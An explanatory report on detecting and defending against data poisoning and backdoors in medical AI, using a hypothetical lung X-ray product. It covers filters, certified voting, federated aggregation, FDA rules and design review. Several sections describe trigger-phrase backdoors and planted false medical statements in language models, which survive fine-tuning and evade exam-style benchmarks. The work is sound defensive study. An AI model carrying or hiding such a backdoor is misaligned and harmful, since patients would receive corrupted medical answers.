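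Abtahi and colleagues extend the claim to medical images, stating that a successful backdoor needs about 200 to 400 poisoned images whether the model trains on 10,000 images or a million. They cite a later version of *BadNets* (2017), one of the first studies of backdoors. The 2017 version tested different shares of altered images in a set of handwritten digits and reported that the backdoor worked when 10% of the training images were altered. In a standard set of 60,000 digits, that is about 6,000 images. This result shows that a backdoor is possible, but not that 200 to 400 images are enough whatever the size of the training set.

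Abtahi and colleagues also cite *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), a study of everyday photographs in which the poisoned share stayed at 1% while the size of the training set varied. The attacks' success rates changed with size but followed no consistent trend, so the poisoned share alone is a poor measure of the danger.

The number of altered images alone is also a poor measure. In another test, Schwarzschild and colleagues altered 250 of the 100,000 training images in TinyImageNet, the same proportion as in the lung software. The success rate ranged from 0% to 44% depending on the type of poisoning, and three of the six types never succeeded in 25 trials. The test allowed only slight changes to each image, so more visible changes might have succeeded more often. Tamang's squares worked with about 47 images, but his training set had only 4,708,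 and he did not vary its size.

Abtahi and colleagues suggest why the number of poisoned images should matter. If training passes over the data three to five times, 250 poisoned images give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures to poisoned data, however many clean images there are. This is plausible for an artificial trigger, because if the trigger never appears in clean images, they can't train the model to ignore it.

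The explanation is much weaker for false labels without a trigger, because correct records of similar patients counteract them. The 250 false labels corrupt half of the 500 records of collapsed lungs in newborns, but they would corrupt only 0.5% of 50,000 such records. Their effect depends on their share within the patient group, so a larger collection helps only if it includes more of those patients. Similarly, if false labels were used to make a pneumonia detector miss disease in particular demographic groups, correctly labelled X-rays from the same groups would counteract them.

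For the lung software, 250 is a reasonable number to plan for, but it is not a known threshold. The manufacturer should not assume that a large collection will dilute a backdoor.

### False alarms

The third premise requires a threshold that separates bad records from needed ones. Suppose a filter detects 90% of altered images and has a false positive rate of 1%. Among the 100,000 X-rays, it flags 225 of the 250 altered images and about 998 of the 99,750 clean ones. The share of flags that are real is

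(0.9 × 250) / (0.9 × 250 + 0.01 × 99,750) ≈ 18%

The table shows how this share changes with the size of the collection and the false positive rate. The 7% in the last row is the rate in Tran and colleagues' tests of spectral signatures.

| Images in the collection | False positive rate | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 225 | 998 | 18% |
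| 1,000,000 | 1% | 225 | 9,998 | 2.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 225 | 100 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 7% | 225 | 6,983 | 3.1% |

If two clinicians each spend two minutes on every flagged image, reviewing the images in the first row takes about 82 hours of work, and reviewing those in the second takes about 680. A stricter threshold for flagging would save time but let more altered images through.

The filter can be useful even if it misses some false labels. If it catches 225 of the 250 false newborn labels and clinicians correct or remove them, 25 remain. Since the data also include 250 correctly labelled collapsed lungs in newborns, the share of wrong labels falls from 50% to at most 9%. That may be low enough for the model to follow the correct labels, but the manufacturer would have to test it on newborns to confirm this.

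### Counting flags by hospital

The manufacturer can get more information from the same flags by counting them for each hospital. A hospital with 5,000 clean images and a false positive rate of 1% should have about 50 flags. If one hospital holds all 250 altered images, it will have about 272 flags (225 on altered images and 47 on clean ones).

Chance cannot explain such a difference. The standard deviation of the count for a clean hospital, a measure of its usual random variation, is

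√(5,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 7

so 272 is more than 30 standard deviations above normal. The manufacturer does not need to know which of the 272 images are altered to see that something is wrong at that hospital.

Counting flags helps much less if the altered images are spread evenly across hospitals. Each hospital then has 12 or 13 altered images and about 61 flags in total. Even among 20 clean hospitals, one or two would be expected to reach 61 flags by chance.

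The filter flags about 1,223 images across all hospitals instead of the expected 1,000, which would also be far outside random variation if the false positive rate were exactly 1%. But the manufacturer cannot know the rate that precisely, and clean data would produce about the same total if the rate were 1.22%. If a filter always flags a fixed share of the images, such as the top 5%, the total is the same whether or not the data is poisoned.

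Flag counts also differ between hospitals for innocent reasons. A children's hospital or one with an old scanner may have 200 flags every year. It is therefore better to compare each hospital with its own earlier deliveries, if there are any, and to look at the flagged images before suspecting anyone.

The manufacturer can repeat the count for each radiologist, labelling program and delivery date, because alterations spread evenly over 20 hospitals may still come from one person who labelled images for all of them.

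### Rare diseases and small patient groups

The clean images that a filter flags are the ones that look least like the rest, and in medicine these often show rare diseases, unusual anatomy or patients from small groups.

The training loss illustrates why a filter has difficulty telling rare images that the model badly needs from mislabelled ones that it should never see. Suppose the model gives a correctly labelled collapsed lung in a newborn a score of only 0.1 for collapse, because it has seen few newborns. The loss is 2.30, the same as for a healthy adult lung with a score of 0.1 and a false "collapsed" label.

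Removing a fixed number of images from each class can take a disproportionate share of a small class. If at most 250 images are assumed to be poisoned, the spectral signatures method removes 375 images from each label. That is 0.4% of the 95,000 images labelled "not collapsed" but 7.5% of the 5,000 labelled "collapsed". The lung software's training set would lose images of collapsed lungs, the condition the software is meant to detect, at 19 times the rate of other images.

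Removing an equal percentage of images from each label avoids this imbalance, but the filter can still remove more from one group of patients than another within a label. If it discards the 5% of "collapsed" images farthest from the class centre, it removes 250. If newborns' images are the farthest from that centre because most patients are adults, all 250 could come from the 500 newborns with collapsed lungs. In that extreme case, the filter would remove half of the newborn cases even though nobody had altered the data.

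A filter with a low average false positive rate can still remove a large share of the clean images from one group of patients. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 100,000 clean images, or 1%, and 2,000 of the 100,000 are X-rays of newborns. If it flags 400 of the newborn X-rays and 600 of the other 98,000 images, the rate is 20% for newborns and 0.6% for everyone else. The manufacturer should calculate the false positive rate separately for each age group, disease and hospital.

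These figures show what could happen, but there is little evidence of how often it does. A limited search up to October 2026 found no study that measured how many rare cases such filters remove from medical datasets. The nearest medical evidence comes from tests of confident learning and similar tools for finding label errors. In Gröger and colleagues' test on skin photographs, deleting the 100 photographs that any one method ranked as most suspect would have discarded at least 65 whose labels the crowd workers had accepted. The test does not show whether those photographs were of rare diseases.

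### Quarantine instead of deletion

Quarantine means keeping flagged images out of training until somebody has examined them. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of a clinician's time but doesn't cause a rare case to be discarded. The manufacturer can therefore set the flagging threshold low enough to catch more of the altered images.

Koh and colleagues studied fully automated filters for datasets too large to inspect by hand, but they point out that a poisoned record that gets past these filters could still look odd to a human expert. People can closely inspect 1,223 X-rays, but not 100,000.

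For each quarantined X-ray, the manufacturer would take these steps:

1. Compare the file and its label with the hospital's original.
2. Have two clinicians do a blinded re-reading, in which they don't see the filter's score either.
3. Return the image to the training set if the file is intact and the readings confirm the label.
4. Correct the label if the readings and the patient's later records show that it is wrong.
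5. Leave the image out if the file has changed without explanation or if the doubt remains, and record the reason.

The first step is needed because a radiologist can read an image correctly and still miss a faint trigger, but this step won't help if somebody altered the image before the hospital archived it.

Step 5 can still remove rare cases from the training data, since clinicians tend to disagree most about unusual images. If the manufacturer leaves out 40 X-rays of newborns, it should try to replace them with 40 verified ones. It should also repeat the subgroup tests after retraining.

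### Certified defences

Certified defences limit the effect that a given number of bad records can have, rather than trying to find those records. They come with a mathematical proof of that limit.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a method based on voting:

1. Divide the training records into separate groups, called partitions. A fixed formula assigns each record to a partition using only the content of that record.
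2. Train one model on each partition.
3. Let all the models classify a new image, and give the answer with the most votes.

Adding or deleting one training record changes only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose the lung software consists of 50 such models, and for one patient 38 vote "collapsed" and 12 vote "not collapsed". Each vote that switches sides narrows the gap by two. If a tie counts as "collapsed", the answer is safe against

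(38 − 12) / 2 = 13

added or deleted records. An altered image counts as two changes, because altering it amounts to deleting the original and adding a false version, which may fall into another partition. The answer therefore survives any six altered images.

The guarantee holds whatever those images look like, so it doesn't depend on any of the three premises behind filtering. Nobody has to identify the altered images or delete a rare case. The guarantee also applies in reverse, so if the manufacturer's data already contains six altered images, the original data would have produced the same answer for this patient.

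The method loses accuracy because each model learns from a small part of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. "Changes tolerated" is the number of records that can be added or deleted while the method is still guaranteed to classify half of the test images correctly.

| Training set | Number of models | Changes tolerated | Accuracy without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
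| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the method tolerated nine changes at an accuracy of 70%. Tran and colleagues' ordinary models reached about 92% to 93% on the same photographs. Those models used a different type of network, so the gap of more than 20 percentage points is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost. Increasing the number of models to 250 reduced the number of tolerated changes to five. Each model then trained on about 200 photographs and was right only 35% of the time.

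The manufacturer could not realistically obtain a guarantee against 250 altered X-rays. They count as 500 changes, and the method can tolerate at most half as many changes as it has models, so the manufacturer would need at least 1,000 models that all gave the same answer. Each model would train on only about 100 X-rays, of which five showed a collapsed lung.

The method works much better if the manufacturer can assume that the images are genuine and only some labels are false. All the models can then learn general features from all the images without using labels, and the method divides only the labels among the models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models tolerated 392 false labels, or 0.8% of the total, at an accuracy of 89%. That percentage is three times the proportion of altered records in the lung software.

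Even this version may fail to protect newborns. The guarantee applies to each test image separately, and 392 is the point at which only half of the test images still have one. With 1,000 partitions and 500 collapsed lungs in newborns, there would be only one labelled case for every two models. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), which trains its models on random samples, notes that class imbalance makes them less accurate and less robust, because each tends to predict the most common class in its sample. Votes on newborns would probably be close or wrong, and a close vote carries little or no guarantee. The manufacturer can at least detect this by comparing the votes for different patient groups.

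Later work has improved the guarantees modestly. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains the models on overlapping groups of records. For a given number of changes, this raised the share of CIFAR-10 test images with a guarantee by up to 3.9 percentage points without losing accuracy. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second vote between the two leading answers, which would not help software with only two possible answers. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that its own guarantee, for models trained on random samples of the data, cannot be made larger without assumptions about how the models learn.

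Voting defences also depend on there being few bad records, as the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out. If 3% of the 100,000 labels are wrong by accident, 3,000 records are bad, far more than any of these guarantees covers.

A manufacturer could make better use of voting by training one model for each hospital. A technician who tampered with one hospital's data could then change only one of 20 votes, whether they altered 250 images or all 5,000. If 15 models voted "collapsed" and five "not collapsed", and ties counted as "collapsed", corrupting the data from any five hospitals would not change the answer. This guarantee follows from the same reasoning, but Levine and Feizi did not test it. Each model would have only about 25 collapsed lungs in newborns to learn from. The guarantee would fail if all 20 hospitals used the same faulty program to extract their labels,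 because one mistake could change every vote.

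## Models built on data the manufacturer cannot inspect

Provenance checks, filters and voting models all require access to the training records, and a manufacturer often holds only some of them. Suppose the lung software starts from an image model that a supplier trained on ten million pictures, and the manufacturer continues the training with its own 100,000 X-rays. The manufacturer can screen those X-rays thoroughly, but they are only about 1% of the images used to train the finished model.

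The manufacturer can inspect a far smaller share of the training data for a device built on a large language model, which learns to produce text from a huge collection of documents. In federated learning, hospitals train a joint model without handing over any records, so the manufacturer may see none of the data.

### Pre-trained models and fine-tuning

The supplier of a pre-trained model has already set its parameters, and the manufacturer then fine-tunes it on a smaller dataset for the medical task. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that most developers lack the computing power and data to train a language model from scratch. In health care, privacy requirements often favour open models that run on local computers, which developers can download from public sites such as Hugging Face.

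Manufacturers that download a model also face the risk that somebody has directly altered its parameters after training. According to Goh and colleagues, such a model can carry false medical information while its benchmark scores stay the same. Inspecting the supplier's entire training set would not rule this out.

Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. *BadNets*, the early backdoor study, retrained a backdoored detector of US traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, and the trigger still reduced accuracy by about 25% on average. Goh and colleagues point out that backdoors in language models can also survive safety training. In the 250-document study, however, clean training gradually weakened one. The outcome seems to depend on the model, the backdoor and the amount of training.

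Fine-tuning should work better on faults that don't depend on a trigger. If the purchased model performs poorly on newborns' lungs, each verified X-ray of a newborn used in fine-tuning helps correct the fault.

### False medical statements in training text

The main medical experiment on language models is by Alber, Yang and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, where it made up 0.001% of the training tokens, according to a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ PSNet, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025).

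Models trained on the altered text were more likely to produce harmful medical statements. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. It is hard to judge the danger to patients from this figure without the rate for a clean model, because a 4.8% rise from a low rate would be much smaller than a rise of 4.8 percentage points.

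A thousandth of one percent of a 100-billion-token training set is a million tokens, or about eight novels. The false text was also concentrated, because the poisoning targeted medical topics, according to NYU Langone, the lead author's medical centre. If a training set held ten million tokens on one treatment and a million of them were false, a tenth of the training text on that treatment would be wrong. The false newborn labels are concentrated in the same way.

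The 250-document study used an even smaller share of poisoned text, but its backdoors responded to a trigger phrase. Alber and colleagues' result is more worrying in one respect, because a doctor could receive a harmful answer without anyone typing a trigger.

Removing the false text beforehand would be difficult. Goh and colleagues consider a full review by medical experts impractical and too expensive at this scale. The FDA has noted that developers of generative AI, which produces new text or images, typically cannot know everything in their datasets. Developers can favour sources with more human moderation, but a manufacturer that buys the finished model cannot influence that choice.

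A manufacturer has more control over instruction tuning, a later stage in which developers train the model on example requests and answers. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to bias the model's answers whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. A manufacturer that does its own instruction tuning has the tuning examples, so its clinicians can read them.

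### Why medical benchmarks missed the fault

In Alber and colleagues' study, corrupted models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. Goh and colleagues point out that widely used medical benchmarks such as MedQA and PubMedQA consist of closed, exam-style questions, which mainly test recall. A model may pick the right option from a list and still write something harmful when a doctor asks an open question.

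A narrow fault also has little effect on an average, as with the newborns. If five of a benchmark's 1,000 questions concern the poisoned topic, a model that gets all five wrong loses at most half a percentage point.

Goh and colleagues expect newer benchmarks to do better, because flawed logic is more likely to show when a model has to work through a complex diagnosis or write a treatment plan. They recommend tests such as OpenAI's HealthBench and Stanford's MedHELM, a collection of 37 benchmarks covering 22 kinds of medical task. However, they do not support this argument with detection rates for poisoned models. A reasoning test that does not cover the poisoned treatment would also miss the fault, so a manufacturer should write its own questions about every drug, disease and patient group its device will handle.

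### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no access to the training text. It compares what the model writes with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical facts stored as links between terms, such as "amoxicillin – treats – bacterial pneumonia". Screening of this kind has three basic steps:

1. A program finds the medical terms in the model's answer and the relationships that the answer claims between them.
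2. It looks for each relationship in the knowledge graph.
3. It flags the answer if the graph does not support a relationship.

If a model wrote that ibuprofen cures bacterial pneumonia, the program would look for "ibuprofen – treats – bacterial pneumonia", find no such link and flag the sentence.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a recall of 91.9% for Alber and colleagues' version, meaning that it caught that share of the harmful content. The F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct), was 85.7%. The formula is

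F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and it gives a precision of about 80%, or one false alarm in every five flags.

In everyday use, false alarms would probably make up a much larger share of the check's flags. Suppose that half of the tested answers were harmful. With a precision of 80%, the check would have wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. If only 10 of 1,000 answers in everyday use were harmful, the check would catch nine of them but also flag more than 220 harmless answers. Only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

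The check also depends on what the graph contains, so it may flag a true statement about a new drug because the graph has no link for it yet. It cannot detect when an answer leaves out a vital warning, because an omission is not a false relationship. An AI scribe can also make errors that no general database covers, such as recording 50 mg when the patient said 5 mg. Knowledge-graph screening is therefore most useful for devices that give general medical advice. A manufacturer can run it on thousands of test answers before release and look for topics where the flags cluster.

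### Averaging updates in federated learning

Federated learning keeps the records inside the hospitals. For the lung software, it would work like this:

1. A central server sends the current model to all 20 hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own X-rays.
3. Each sends back an update, which lists how much its training changed every parameter.
4. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the model and starts the next round.

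In the simplest version, step 4 takes the mean of the updates, so a single hospital can change the model by any amount if it sends large enough numbers. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a calculation that is less affected by extreme values, such as the median. The table shows invented updates to one parameter from five hospitals.

| Situation | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
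| All updates sound, similar patients | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| E sends a corrupted update | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | −2.00 | −0.32 | 0.10 |
| All updates sound, but only E treats newborns | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

In the second row, the corrupted update reverses the direction of the mean but barely moves the median. As long as fewer than half of the hospitals send corrupted updates, the median of each parameter stays within the range of the uncorrupted updates.

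The third row shows a drawback of the median. Hospital E is a children's hospital, and its update contains everything the model could learn about newborns in that round, but the median discards it completely. The numbers available to the server show only that one hospital differs from the other four, not whether the cause is tampering or younger patients.

Differences between honest hospitals also let an attacker move the median further. If hospitals A to D in the first row send their usual updates, hospital E can move the median only between 0.10 and 0.11. If their scanners and patients differ, and they instead send −0.50, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.60, hospital E can move it anywhere between −0.10 and 0.20, a range 30 times as wide. Training repeats this calculation over many rounds.

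If a technician has put false labels in a hospital's records, the hospital's computer still trains normally, and the update it sends may be well inside the usual range. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. This protects patients, since an individual update can leak information about the records behind it, but it also prevents the server from taking the median of the updates.

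Federated learning makes it harder to trace a fault to its source, according to Abtahi and colleagues. In their scenario B1, one compromised institution teaches a joint pathology model to misclassify rare cancers, and none of the other institutions can examine its data. They suggest that data stewards track which hospital's local model disagrees most with the others. They have not tested the idea, and a children's hospital would probably stand out too, because its patients differ from those of other hospitals.

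The manufacturer can reduce the problem by grouping hospitals with similar patients before it compares their updates. It can also send its screening programs to the hospitals, as in the federated version of spectral signatures, and ask each one how many records were flagged. A compromised hospital could report a false number, so an independent auditor should repeat the check at some sites.

### What privacy law forbids

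Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes data poisoning harder to detect. They suggest that HIPAA, the US law on health information, and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, may restrict the comparisons between patients and institutions that would reveal an attack. In their abstract, they first write that such rules "may inadvertently complicate" detection, but later present substantial delays as a result. Those delays come from hypothetical scenarios, and no measurement shows how much either law delays detection.

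Both laws limit who may see records that identify a patient. A hospital would break them if it sent its archive to a manufacturer without the patients' permission or another legal basis. But neither law generally forbids data sanitisation. Subject to the usual safeguards, a hospital can compare its training files with its own archive, ask its radiologists to re-read a sample, and tell the manufacturer how many errors it found. It may also be able to share records after removing the identifiers, though the two laws set different standards for removing them.

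Much of the remaining difficulty is practical. Twenty hospitals may store their records in different formats, and each legal department may want a different contract. The hospitals may also lack a shared code for identifying patients who attended more than one of them. The project agreement may prohibit records from leaving the hospital, even where the law would allow it. When a hospital refuses an inspection on privacy grounds, the manufacturer should ask whether the restriction comes from the law or a contract, because a contract is easier to change.

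### Evidence from the supplier

For a purchased model, the manufacturer has to rely on indirect evidence. The table lists five kinds.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier evaluation | Whether the supplier has sound procedures for choosing, screening and testing data | Whether those procedures caught the corruption in this model |
| Signed weights | That the file is the one the supplier signed | Whether the model was sound when the supplier signed it |
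| Inventory of models and datasets | Which devices contain a component that later proves faulty | Whether a listed component is faulty now, and what the supplier left out |
| Contractual access to data records | Where the data came from, how the supplier filtered it, and the quality of a sample | Errors outside the sample, and later changes to the parameters |
| Tests on arrival | Errors on the patient groups, topics and triggers tested | Faults that appear only with an untested group, topic or trigger |

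Supplier evaluation starts with questions about the training data. Goh and colleagues want developers to document the sources of their data, how they selected it and which quality filters they applied. For a model trained on clinical notes, that includes which record systems the notes came from and their dates. They would also give extra scrutiny to any training process that outsiders cannot audit. Even good documentation is weaker evidence than the records themselves, because a supplier can describe a good filter that still missed false statements.

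*Signed weights* extend the hashes used for X-rays to the model, whose weights are most of its parameters. The supplier computes a hash of the model file and signs it with a secret key, and the manufacturer checks the signature with a matching public key. This detects tampering on a download site but, as with the X-rays, does not protect against faults present before signing. The manufacturer also cannot verify the file if it can only access the model over the internet, as with many commercial language models.

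An *inventory* records the exact version and hash of each model in a device, the model it was derived from, and the datasets used at every stage. If a supplier announces a fault in one version, the manufacturer can use the inventory to find the affected devices within minutes. Without one, the manufacturer may not know that two of its products were derived from the same corrupted model.

The manufacturer can negotiate contractual access most easily before the purchase. It could ask for the right to inspect the supplier's logs and to draw a random sample of the medical text. If 0.001% of the documents were false, a sample of 1,200 would have only about a 1% chance of including a false one, so it is better to sample within each medical topic, as with patient groups.

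*Tests on arrival* are the only item in the table that examines how the model behaves. The manufacturer should run the backdoor tests described earlier, along with subgroup tests on verified patients, both on delivery and after fine-tuning. A fault already present on delivery cannot have come from the manufacturer's own data. Clean results are weaker evidence for a purchased model than for one trained in-house, because a supplier could in theory have planted one of the undetectable backdoors described earlier.

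Goh and colleagues combine several of these measures in a two-stage procedure that checks the origin of the data and then the integrity of the model. If a model passes the first stage but fails the second, they advise escalating the case instead of simply rejecting the model, because the failure may be a sign of a sophisticated attack. A manufacturer that switched suppliers without reporting the failure would leave other customers with the same faulty model.

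### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA asked for public comment on devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. It does not address whether the FDA already has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. The deadline for comments was 19 October, and *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports more than 500 comments. The discussion paper would not cover the lung software, because that software classifies images and generates nothing, but it could cover a medical adviser built on a language model.

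Much of the FDA's discussion paper concerns foundation models, general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA recognises that manufacturers may be unable to see how a supplier trained, tested or updated such a model. The manufacturer would still be responsible. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) interprets the paper to mean that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not only the foundation model.

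The FDA's main idea for closing the information gap is a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The supplier would send confidential information directly to the agency, and manufacturers could refer to it in their applications with the supplier's permission. Hall Render lists possible contents, including the origin of the training data, known failures, results for different patient groups, and commitments about updates. Having a file would not mean that the model was approved for any medical use.

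Such a file could help an FDA reviewer notice that a supplier had trained its model on unfiltered web text. It would help the manufacturer much less, because the supplier need not show it the contents, and a description of where the data came from does not show which documents are false. Suppliers may also choose not to take part, and the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" in a question quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

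A supplier can also replace a foundation model after the manufacturer has finished testing. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A contract could require the supplier to give advance notice and keep the old version available. As a technical control, the manufacturer could ask the model the same few thousand questions every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. This would reveal many changes, but an update that added a backdoor might leave all those answers the same.

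Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market if monitoring afterwards were stronger. That would shift the work of catching corrupted training data from design review to monitoring. Periodic retesting and reviews by clinicians may catch a decline that affects many patients. A fault confined to one drug or one small group could take much longer to notice, and patients would receive harmful answers in the meantime.

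## What a design review can catch

The manufacturer of the lung software can use a filter to find unusual X-rays, but not to judge whether it was sensible to take most of the newborns' X-rays from one hospital. People have to judge such decisions, and medical device law already requires a design review where they can do so.

### The legal definition

Clause 7.3.5 of ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical device companies, requires manufacturers to hold systematic design reviews at suitable stages of a project, following a documented plan. The reviewers evaluate whether the results of the design work can meet the requirements, and identify and propose any necessary action.

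The older US definition, quoted in the FDA's *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997), went further by requiring the examination to evaluate "the adequacy of the design requirements" as well. The difference matters for corrupted data because a model that misses 40% of collapsed lungs in newborns can still meet the lung software's specification if it requires only an overall sensitivity of 88%. The reviewers should ask why the specification has no figure for newborns.

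Clause 7.3.5 of ISO 13485 has been part of US law since 2 February 2026 because the FDA incorporated the standard into its own rule by reference, according to the agency's current inspection programme. US law sorts devices by risk into classes I to III. The online text of the rule, in the eCFR's *Requirements for a quality management system*, applies the design requirements to classes II and III and to class I devices automated with software. A low risk class therefore doesn't exempt a medical AI device from design review.

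Several other checks have similar names or involve the same people:

| Activity | Question | Example for the lung software |
|---|---|---|
| Design verification | Does the design meet its specification? | An engineer compares the measured sensitivity with the specified one |
| Design validation | Does the device meet users' needs in its intended use? | Emergency doctors use the software on realistic cases |
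| Code review | Is this piece of code correct? | A programmer reads the script that extracts labels from reports |
| Design review | Do the decisions and evidence so far justify going on? | Radiologists, engineers and others examine where the labels came from and how the team tested them |
| Internal audit | Does the company follow its own quality procedures? | An auditor checks that the review took place and that somebody completed the agreed actions |
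| Regulator's review | Does the application support putting the device on the market? | An FDA reviewer reads the manufacturer's test results |

The FDA's 1997 guidance treats a colleague's check of a single document as verification, even if the company calls it a review, because the check is not comprehensive or multidisciplinary. The results of the check go to the design review along with the other evidence.

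The word "validation" is especially confusing. The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices notes that AI developers often use it to mean tuning a model during development. If an engineer reports a "validation accuracy" of 94%, a quality manager may think doctors have already tried the finished device, when the engineer only means a score on data used to choose between models.

The regulator's review does not replace the manufacturer's own. Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to the same FDA draft, the agency generally doesn't assess compliance with the quality system rule when it reviews a 510(k) application. Its inspectors may look at design reviews later. The FDA's inspection programme requires them to cover design review at a first routine inspection and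 before the agency approves a high-risk device. At later routine inspections, they only have to choose one topic from design and development, which may not be design review.

### Participants and records

Clause 7.3.5 requires the participants to include representatives of the functions concerned with the stage under review, along with other specialist personnel. For the lung software's training data, that would mean at least the data engineers, the machine-learning team and a radiologist. Purchasing staff are easy to forget, but they know what the hospitals promised in their contracts and which of them refused an inspection. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), which introduced the current rule, lists purchasing among the departments that can contribute to a review at a large company.

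The 1997 guidance also says that reviewers should be at least as technically competent as the developers, so a small company may have to hire a consultant.

The manufacturer must record the results of the review and any necessary actions, and identify the design under review, the participants and the date. For software that learns from data, "the design" should include the exact version of the dataset and its hash. Otherwise, if somebody changes 250 labels a week after the meeting, nobody can show which labels the reviewers approved.

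### Reviewer independence before and after February 2026

The former US rule, 21 CFR 820.30(e), contained a safeguard that the current rule lacks. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives the old wording on review participants, and the 1997 guidance reproduces the whole requirement.

| | Former rule, 21 CFR 820.30(e) | Current rule, through ISO 13485 clause 7.3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Departments | Representatives of all functions concerned with the stage | Representatives of functions concerned with the stage |
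| Specialists | Any that are needed | Other specialist personnel |
| Independent reviewer | At least one person without direct responsibility for the stage | No explicit requirement |
| Record | Results, design, date and reviewers | Results, necessary actions, design, participants and date |

Before the rule became final, several companies and other commenters noticed that it no longer explicitly required independent review. The FDA agreed. It still called independent review important to design, but considered clause 7.3.5 flexible enough for manufacturers to balance this against their staffing, and let them choose the reviewers. ISO 13485 is stricter about internal audits, in which auditors may not audit their own work.

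The old requirement for an independent reviewer was modest. The FDA accepted in 1997 that complete independence is very difficult in a small company, and in practice asked for "a fresh perspective" from someone who had not been significantly involved in the work. That person could be a colleague. A manufacturer can now technically comply with a review in which the engineer who wrote the labelling rules, the manager who chose the hospitals and a radiologist who labelled some of the images all assess their own decisions.

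The manufacturer of the lung software should keep the independent reviewer anyway, since the review takes only one person's time. The reviewer should also be someone who did not choose the data suppliers, write the labelling program or set the filter thresholds. A software engineer from another project may have had no responsibility for the design stage but still have written the script that extracted the labels.

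### Faults that a filter leaves in place

A filter scores the records in a dataset without examining how the dataset was made. Reviewers can ask how it was made, and some faults can only be found that way.

A design review can catch a flawed labelling protocol. Suppose the labelling program marks an X-ray as "not collapsed" whenever the radiologist's report does not mention a collapse. A radiologist who checks a patient with a known collapse every morning may write only "unchanged since yesterday", and the program then labels that image incorrectly. The program makes the same mistake every time, so a model may learn it. A radiologist who reads the labelling rule at the review could notice the problem without opening any images.

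Relying on one source can be dangerous even when every record is correct. If 450 of the 500 X-rays of newborns with collapsed lungs come from one children's hospital, a filter should pass them all, but a single technician or faulty export at that hospital could corrupt nine-tenths of the software's examples of the condition. Reviewers can spot this dependence in a table of cases by hospital and ask the manufacturer to find a second supplier or have clinicians re-read all 450 images.

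An unexplained change between dataset versions is another warning sign. Suppose versions 3 and 4 contain the same 100,000 images, but version 3 had 5,250 labelled "collapsed" and version 4 has 5,000. Somebody has changed at least 250 labels, either to correct or corrupt them. A filter that runs only on version 4 can't detect that the labels changed. A program should compare the versions and list every changed record, because 250 changes in each direction would leave the totals the same. A person still has to decide whether a log entry such as "label clean-up" adequately explains the changes.

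The test set may come from the same suspect source as the training data. Suppose a manufacturer distrusts one hospital's images and removes them from the training set but leaves others in the test set. A model trained on the remaining, correct data will disagree with the hospital's false test labels, and its score may fall. An engineer who looks only at the score could conclude that the removal harmed the model and restore the false records. A reviewer who asks where the test images came from can prevent that mistake.

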